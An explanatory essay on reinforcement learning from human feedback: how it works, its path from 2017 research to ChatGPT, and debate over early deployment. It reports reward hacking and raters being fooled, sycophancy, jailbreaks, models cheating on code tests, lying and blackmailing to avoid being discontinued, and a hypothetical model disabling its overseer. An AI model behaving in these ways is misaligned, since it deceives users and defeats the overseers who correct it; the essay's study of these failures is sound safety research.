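# Was early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback worth it for what it taught about the method's failures?

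## How training on human feedback works and how it reached products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published the version that later work builds on. They presented it partly as safety research, as a way to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Within six years it had become a standard late stage in building commercial chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models that relied on it.

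Defenders of the early work on human feedback argue that it showed researchers how the method fails while models were still too weak to do much damage. Critics argue that it turned an awkward research tool into something people would pay for, which sped up the development of the powerful systems that had worried the method's inventors. Judging between them requires knowing what the training does to a model and who decided how to use it.

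### The procedure

A chatbot starts as a pretrained language model, a large neural network trained on internet text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a network writes fluently, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common online. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this mismatch as a misaligned objective. They built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and ChatGPT later used their method almost unchanged.

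Training on human feedback begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. The resulting "supervised" model already behaved something like an assistant. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training doesn't distinguish between important errors, such as inventing a fact, and trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym.

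The next step is to collect comparisons, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranks them. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Contractors rank answers instead of giving them marks out of ten because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores and comparisons are almost as useful, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People aren't very consistent about comparisons either. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

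Nobody can afford a human verdict on every output in a long training run, so engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the verdicts. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair, with $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, training reduces the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

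where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the idea to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other; the gap between two rewards gives the chance that a person picks one answer over the other. Only the gap matters. A reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

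Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, gets a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No person rates anything at this stage, which for InstructGPT ran on 31,000 prompts. Left to itself, the process would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including text unlike anything a labeler ever saw, where the scores mean very little. So the designers subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

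$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model gives it. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the supervised model's. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away.

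According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. This guards against *overoptimization*, which means training so hard against a reward model that the score it gives keeps rising while true quality falls. InstructGPT's full objective had another term that mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement learning without it had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

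### A small example

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks why most coasts have two high tides a day. Answer A explains it clearly, and answer B is correct but rambles. An early, badly fitted reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, which implies a probability of $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.43, that a rater will prefer A. The rater does prefer A, so the loss is $-\ln 0.43$, or about 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If A scores 1 and B scores 0 after many such comparisons, the predicted probability rises to $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31.

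Now the policy. Pretend that A and B are the only possible answers and that the supervised model gives A 30% of the time. For a fixed reward model, the policy that does best on the penalised objective has a known form: multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, A's weight is $0.3 \times e \approx 0.82$ against 0.7 for B, and A's share rises from 30% to 54%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 76%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it passes 99.9% and B has all but disappeared. (PPO only approximates this, and real models choose among astronomically many answers.)

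The calculation doesn't take into account why the rater picked A. If A had been confident but wrong, and the rater had believed it, every number would be the same. The method optimises for predicted approval, and a rater's approval is only as reliable as their judgement.

Engineers have since varied the method considerably. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to fit a model to the comparisons without repeatedly sampling and scoring outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The basic process is still to score outputs and train the model to produce high-scoring ones more often.

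### Three failures

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, if raters prefer long answers, a model can score higher by padding its answers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was often too wordy, partly for this reason (OpenAI, 2022).

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Casper and colleagues described it as pandering to evaluators' biases, but added that pretrained models do it too and that it remains unclear how much RLHF contributes to it.

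A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get a forbidden answer by asking the model to write it as dialogue in a play.

Sycophancy can be a case of reward hacking, with human approval as the score. Jailbreaks are different, because even if raters judged every example correctly, a user can still find an input that the examples didn't cover.

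### From experiment to product

In the 2017 experiments, which involved no language, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The method was meant to require little human feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand. The researchers linked the work to existing concerns that the objectives of reinforcement learning systems might not match human values.

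Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI, tried the method on a language model that same year, but the prototype did not look good enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to try again, and its paper, by Ziegler and colleagues, came out in September 2019. The team used a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a chosen style, and raters preferred the results to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and was less clearly a success, because the model may have been exploiting shortcuts its labelers took.

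Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In September 2020 the team reported much better summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary to one by the post's author. Their model of 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained on demonstrations but not on human comparisons. They again cited long-term concerns about misaligned AI as part of their motive. But the technique now looked ready for production, and some of the team began applying it there in an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

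That January OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API, the paid service through which developers send text to a model from their own software. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described this period as a pilot with select customers. Ouyang and colleagues write that the prompts for their study came from users of earlier models, which had been trained only on demonstrations. The users typed these prompts into a web page for trying out models, and OpenAI used them in the next round of training.

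OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API on 27 January 2022. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it described this as the first application of its alignment research to a product. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. The training took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining. OpenAI suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

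The models OpenAI sold through its API differed from those in the paper. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement said that the API versions used the same human feedback data but "a similar but slightly different training method". Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* later described the method for one of them, text-davinci-002, as supervised training on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, without PPO. Scale, a data-labelling company, called the next model, text-davinci-003, a true RLHF model. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT. So for much of 2021 and 2022, developers seem to have been buying models trained on human feedback but not, strictly speaking, with RLHF. Whether that period counts as experience with RLHF therefore depends on the model.

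OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had taken a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training early that year, and applied the InstructGPT method to it, with new data in which trainers wrote both sides of a conversation. During InstructGPT's training, labelers had put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. With ChatGPT, OpenAI instead tried to make the model refuse such requests, but warned that it would sometimes comply.

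The service was free to anyone with an OpenAI account, and Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, called it an "early demo", as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI said it launched the service partly to learn about problems it did not yet know of, and it ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. It described the release as part of a policy of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive systems to learn from their use before stronger ones arrive.

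### Three decisions

Using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involved at least three choices, spread over more than five years, though people often argue about whether it was worth it as if it had been a single choice.

Early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback took three forms. The first was published research. Between 2017 and 2020, this produced papers, some released code and data, and models whose outputs went mainly to paid raters. The second was selling developers access to models trained this way, which were available on a small scale from January 2021 and became the default in January 2022. This brought in revenue and customers with real tasks, but OpenAI still limited the public's exposure by reviewing applications before they went live, offering content filters and monitoring for misuse. The third was a free chatbot open to everyone, which let people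 use the model without going through a developer and removed most of the friction.

None of these steps made the next inevitable. OpenAI could have published the summarization paper and sold nothing, or gone on selling API access for years without a public chatbot. DeepMind was also using the method by then, and had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. OpenAI's projects shared only some of their people. ChatGPT's credits include Lowe, Long Ouyang and Jan Leike, who had all worked on InstructGPT, but not Christiano, who had left almost two years earlier. The lessons of the Atari and summarization experiments are therefore a reason to have run those experiments, but the launch of ChatGPT needs a separate justification. Nor should the commercial rush after that launch automatically be counted against the 2017 paper.

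## The argument for learning from early use

The case for early use rests on six premises. Publishing the research, selling access to developers, and releasing a free chatbot were three separate decisions, and justifying some of them requires more of the premises than justifying others.

1. Reasoning alone could not settle how RLHF would fail. All three decisions need this premise. If researchers could have worked out the failures on paper, nobody had to build anything to learn about them.
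2. Early use revealed those failures. All three decisions need this as well, and each needs discoveries of its own.
3. The stakes were low, meaning that no single failure, or small number of failures, would do severe or irreversible harm. This is hardly in doubt for a summarizer whose outputs went to paid raters. It matters more for selling access, and most for a chatbot open to anyone.
4. The lessons hold for stronger models. All three decisions need this if the aim is to make powerful AI safe, since a lesson that applied only to GPT-3 would have lost most of its value when GPT-3 became obsolete.
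5. Researchers could not have learned as much without products. The research doesn't need this premise at all. Selling access does, and the free chatbot needs a stricter version, on which the public taught OpenAI things that paying developers, hired testers and its own staff could not.
6. The lessons were worth the commercial acceleration. Each decision needs this, but only for the acceleration that it caused itself.

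So someone can defend the research and condemn the chatbot without contradiction. Defenders of early use differ mainly in which of these premises they rely on.

### Building the simple version first

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano defended the 2017–2020 research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable model might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly, which safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*.

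Few people were working on those problems with human feedback in mind. According to Christiano, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing those flaws. At first he considered a version with feedback generated by an algorithm, which would have shown that a practical amount of feedback was enough. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

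Christiano mainly argues that it's hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before somebody has built a basic solution. A researcher in 2016 might have wanted to study a speculative failure that RLHF wouldn't fix. A sceptic could have answered that nobody had built RLHF, that nobody had seen the failure, and that existing models already misbehaved in ordinary ways. Christiano thinks most audiences would have sided with the sceptic. He also thinks that building the method shows researchers which worries to drop. In his view, much of the earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and was necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of feedback.

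Several more ambitious proposals use the same components. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI systems help people evaluate outputs that are too difficult to evaluate unaided. Both require a model that can learn from costly human judgements. Plain human feedback also gives researchers a baseline for judging whether the extra complexity of these schemes helps.

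None of this depends on a product. When a critic blamed RLHF for the investment rush after ChatGPT, Christiano disputed the size of the effect, but he accepted that someone could reasonably consider the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He also expects the great majority of effective safety work to come later, from people working with systems much closer to being dangerous. On his account, the early research was mostly groundwork. This is a more modest claim than saying that early use taught researchers how RLHF fails, and it is easier to defend.

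In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers next find out how to get a model's best work on tasks where it has more knowledge than the people training it. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering whether to fund such research. For example, GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

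She suggested a test she called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then help the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could. For example, people fluent in English and French first train a translation model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Then people who know only one of the languages try to match the result, perhaps with a dictionary or help from other models. The fluent speakers take no part in this second round, but researchers judge it against their earlier work. The exercise is practice for a time when no human is expert enough to check the model directly.

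Cotra hoped that serious problems would first appear while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers had time to study them properly. She was unsure how much this would help with treacherous turns, though she thought small cases of treachery would probably come before large ones. Her case therefore depends on low stakes and on lessons that carry over to stronger models, not on sales. She wanted researchers to make models useful, but she told them not to make the models bigger, and to choose harder tasks than a business would, such as training a translation model without the bilingual people a company would hire.

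### Learning from customers

Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, wrote the company's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI published it three months before ChatGPT. They argued that selling access helped their research because customers brought very diverse tasks they cared about enough to pay for. Some customers had also told OpenAI that they found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models. OpenAI hadn't known this, and its tests on public benchmarks had not detected it.

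That discovery came through a product, as premise 5 requires, but it is closer to a customer complaint than to a warning about dangerous AI. OpenAI's reports of misuse from the same year bear more directly on safety. The three researchers considered RLHF a building block for better methods and did not expect it to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They also warned that if progress came in sudden jumps, most of what they had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

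Leike was optimistic because researchers could try things and see what happened. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that they had "a real angle of attack on the problem that we can actually iterate on". But a research team can iterate without selling anything, and the 2022 argument for the API was only that customers made the feedback richer.

By 2025 OpenAI was defending deployment as a way to learn how to make AI safe. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explained that it had once imagined AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then only practice for that moment by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful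 systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. People who expected sudden progress thought the launch harmed safety, while those who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn.

Even if progress is continuous, which matters a great deal for premise 4, OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow. A company could learn from every system in a gradual series by having its staff and a few hundred selected customers use each one. To argue from gradual progress to public release, OpenAI also has to show that it learns something from public use that it wouldn't learn from this smaller group. Its other reasons for releasing models are that society gets time to adapt and that people get the benefits sooner. Those may be good reasons, but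 they aren't about learning how RLHF fails.

OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepted that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it would test them in secure settings or give access only to trusted users. Its policy therefore depends on the stakes staying low, and OpenAI usually judges whether they are, even though it earns money from releases. Christiano was also defending his own past work, but unlike OpenAI, he wasn't arguing for a business plan.

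Anthropic, whose founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, took a position between these. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, because some problems and some safety methods appear only in large ones. But Anthropic said its evidence came mostly from training and evaluating models, which it can do privately. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began deploying Claude after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

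People disagreed about whether RLHF "really" counted as safety research, and Anthropic said that it did. Anthropic's later methods built on RLHF, including Constitutional AI, which replaces some human feedback with feedback from an AI model that follows written principles. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research on the most capable models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that researchers who were too cautious would end up studying systems far behind everyone else's.

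Anthropic's version of the argument depends little on premise 5, since a company can experiment on a model it hasn't released. But unlike Christiano's defence of the Atari and summarization experiments, it does require someone to build large models. That makes the acceleration in premise 6 harder to dismiss, even before any model goes on sale.

### What researchers predicted

Researchers had predicted the main failures before chatbots showed them to the public, so nobody had to release ChatGPT to learn that training for approval could produce flattery. Amodei and others described reward hacking in 2016. In 2021, a commenter on Cotra's proposal thought the most likely result of relying on human judgement was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. In August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote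 that OpenAI's models might learn to tell their evaluators what they wanted to hear instead of the truth.

But these were predictions of what could happen, without any estimate of how often. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it flatters users in one conversation out of ten thousand or one out of five, and whether the next model will do it more. Researchers also need to know what causes the flattery. Pretrained models show some of it too, so the incentives in RLHF can't be the whole explanation. And no one could tell from a general warning about pleasing evaluators that InstructGPT would seem less creative to some of its customers.

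Some predictions were wrong. Many people believed human feedback would be too expensive, but the 2017 experiments needed very little of it. Christiano, by contrast, was too optimistic about techniques like debate. He expected them to start working in interesting ways on one of the smaller models in the GPT-3 family, and later said he had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Both are good examples for premise 1, and both came from research.

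Leike, who had since moved to Anthropic, gave an example of his own misplaced pessimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was worried about models trained with much more reinforcement learning than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. He later said his internal memo about these problems "didn't age well". Anthropic added fairly simple training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour by AI agents, and by Leike's account the misbehaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

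The evidence for that improvement comes from the developer. Leike described Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the results, as very imperfect. He also said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could understand what their models did. The harder problem of supervising models whose actions people can't follow remained unsolved. But Leike knew the theory and the models as well as almost anyone, and he still learned by trying that he had misjudged how hard these particular failures would be to reduce.

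Seeing a failure can also persuade people who aren't persuaded by arguments. This was part of Christiano's reason for doing the work, and he expected future models to provide more such evidence. In December 2022 he described an experiment in which a model behaves well while its overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it is capable enough, with no failed attempts to give a warning. He thought such evidence would convince leading AI companies to slow down. The sceptic he was talking to doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would be enough. The early failures of RLHF don't settle that disagreement. A summarizer that exploits its labelers' shortcuts can persuade an engineer that reward hacking is real, but it isn't frightening and may not persuade a company to stop.

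This exposes a mismatch between the first two premises. The danger that most needs experiments is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model acts as though it shares its trainers' goals because doing so helps it pursue different ones later. Christiano considers its likelihood a completely open empirical question. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. That is a clear statement of premise 1. But the models of 2017–2022 were probably too weak for experiments on them to answer the question. Early use mostly revealed failures that people had already predicted in outline, and researchers learned much less from it about deceptive alignment, the failure they disagreed about most.

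Another worry is that RLHF makes problems harder to see. Raters mark down whatever looks bad, so training removes it and leaves behind anything that looks fine but isn't. A developer that keeps correcting the problems it notices will end up with a model that seems aligned whether or not it is. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison, or train a model with deliberately weak overseers and have better ones check the results. He also argued that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same symptoms with cruder fixes. This is a good answer for a laboratory that runs those comparisons, but it is less reassuring about a company that learns of failures mainly from its users' complaints, because users can't report mistakes they don't detect.

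### Leaving the work to companies

Even if experiments were necessary, safety researchers might not have been the right people to run them. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so they would have developed RLHF anyway. Safety researchers, who were few, could have left that work to the companies and spent their time on problems RLHF wouldn't fix, such as models that learn to win approval instead of doing what people want, or that pick up unintended goals during training.

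Christiano agreed that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, but argued that developing it sooner let researchers start sooner on whatever came next. He also thought it was good to steer developers towards a clean method with a reward they could change, rather than a collection of hacks. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without Christiano, it would have taken another year or so for anyone to produce a human feedback paper similar in scale and quality to the 2020 summarization work. She also thought it mattered who did the work, because an engineer using human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed might develop similar techniques, but would be much less likely to keep asking whether those techniques would work on models more capable than their overseers.

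Researchers made some use of this head start. By August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had trained a model to write critical comments on its own answers in a summarization task. With those comments, people found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong. The comments are an early version of the help people will need when they can no longer judge a model's work alone.

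But Christiano has said the most compelling objection to his work's impact is that most of the follow-up techniques didn't work very well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. On this view, safety researchers could have waited for companies to build RLHF and used the time on approaches better suited to small models. If so, part of the year that Cotra thought they had gained was of little use to them.

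The length of the head start also affects the downsides. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, it may have brought forward the products that rely on it by as much as a year. Defenders therefore have to assume the same head start when they count the lessons as when they count the acceleration. Critics have to be consistent too, because if companies were about to build RLHF anyway, safety researchers wasted some effort but can't have done much to cause the boom that followed. The best case for the early research is that it came when researchers had a next step in mind and companies had little use for the method, so a year's head start could help the researchers more than the companies.

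## Reward hacking in the first human-feedback systems

A model trained on human ratings can go wrong even when the training works as designed. Sometimes the raters approve of something the designers didn't want, which can be fixed by giving them clearer instructions or a better view of the work, or by finding more careful raters. The reward model can also give high scores to outputs the raters would reject, and the remedy then is to collect more comparisons or train less against the score. OpenAI's experiments between 2017 and 2020 included cases of both, and a programming error that produced worse text than either.

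### Outputs that fooled the raters

The best-known case is a simulated robot hand, which OpenAI showed in a blog post about the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI wanted the hand to grasp a ball, but the person judging it saw only video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the person approved. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the reward model had learned the person's judgement correctly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites the hand as a case of raters choosing what only appears to match their intent. The hand is a laboratory demonstration reported without numbers, and the 2017 paper doesn't mention it.

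In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and paid workers hired through Scale to pick the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. The workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they had an equally strong preference for a program that just outputs the first three sentences of the text, which suggests that the result reflects how the raters judged summaries more than how well the model wrote them.

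The copying is partly explained by the instructions, which told workers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, they found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained only on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, often because it swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. The copying model had "degenerated", in the researchers' word, into producing dull but accurate summaries. They also suspected that some workers checked mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

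Stiennon and colleagues later found that part of the evidence against the workers was unreliable. They looked at 143 news articles for which they had ratings of both the human-written summary and the first three sentences. In 20 of them, workers had rated the first three sentences much higher. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were highlights from news sites, apparently written for readers who had already seen the headline. The workers' ratings on news were mostly reasonable, and the human-written summaries were a poor standard to judge them against. This doesn't make the Reddit result any better, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether raters were fooled without checking individual cases.

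### A reversed sign

The 2019 team also accidentally trained a model towards the text its raters liked least. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English.

The task was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, and the instructions told workers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. Because the reward's sign was reversed, those low ratings became strong rewards. The model soon produced only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing the idea of the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

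The model did what the code specified, so this wasn't strictly reward hacking, but it is still one of the more useful findings of the early work. It showed that a mistake in the reward can produce competent pursuit of the opposite goal, where someone might previously have expected obvious nonsense. The people who could see it happening had no way to stop it, though only contractors on a research project were exposed.

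### Scores that stopped tracking quality

For both the robot hand and the copying summarizers, the reward model's scores matched the raters' judgments, but the two can also differ. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so that they could keep training the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. To test whether this mattered, they ran a version with all the comparisons gathered at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

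In these tests, a program with access to the game's real score chose between the clips and always chose correctly, so human error didn't cause the failure. But the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of what makes for good Pong. Training then pushed the agent into situations where that part wasn't enough. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

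Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated reward hacking in language models in 2020, this time with human raters. They trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each summarizer's output with summaries written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries in the labelers' judgment, but heavier training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the most heavily trained summarizers, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

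The most heavily trained model in "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reached a KL divergence of about 250, against 14 to 18 for the models reported as the main results. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its other summaries used nearly the same template, whatever the subject, and repeatedly included pleas for help. They still conveyed the gist of each post, so the reward model's scores still depended at least partly on content.

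To find the reward model's weak spots, the team also had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the model preferred the edited versions. When an improvement made the summary longer, the larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) and people both preferred it 89% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only about 63–66% of the time. This *length bias* also affected the summarizers trained on feedback, which wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of their advantage over a model of the same size trained on demonstrations.

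A larger reward model fixed some weaknesses but not others. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model mostly got this right. But when the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%.

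### Measuring the peak

By 2020, OpenAI knew that quality rises and later falls as training against a reward model continues. Nobody knew the shape of the curve, because measuring each point takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, treating its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

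The proxy here approximates the gold model, as an ordinary reward model approximates human raters. But researchers can get the true score of any answer from the gold model almost for free.

They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without any further training. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. For both they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The true score followed

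$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

where "bon" stands for best-of-n and "RL" for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the average gold score. It starts at zero for the original model, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs how quickly true quality improves, and $\beta$ governs how strongly further optimization eats into the improvement. Both coefficients differ between the two methods, and they can vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it.

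With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$. The true score peaks there at $\alpha^2/(4\beta) = 1.25$. The KL divergence at that point is $d^2 = 6.25$. For this method it depends only on the number of samples $n$, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak falls at about 1,400 answers per prompt.

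| Answers sampled per prompt ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Ten answers are enough to get more than 70% of the possible gain. Going from 1,400 to 60,000 requires over 40 times as many answers and makes the result slightly worse.

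For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The slope is now $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 2$. That puts the peak at $d \approx 7.4$, or a KL divergence of about 55, with a true score of $\beta d \approx 1.48$. If training continues to a KL divergence of 200, the score drops to 0.99. At about 403 the model is no better than when it started. (Reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the two sets of distances aren't comparable.)

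A slightly better reward model makes a large difference. In the experiments, $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got bigger, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. If $\beta$ drops from 0.2 to 0.18 in the example, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 to 106, and the best attainable score rises from 1.48 to 1.86. Unless they pay for human judgments, engineers on a real project see only the proxy's score, which keeps rising past the peak.

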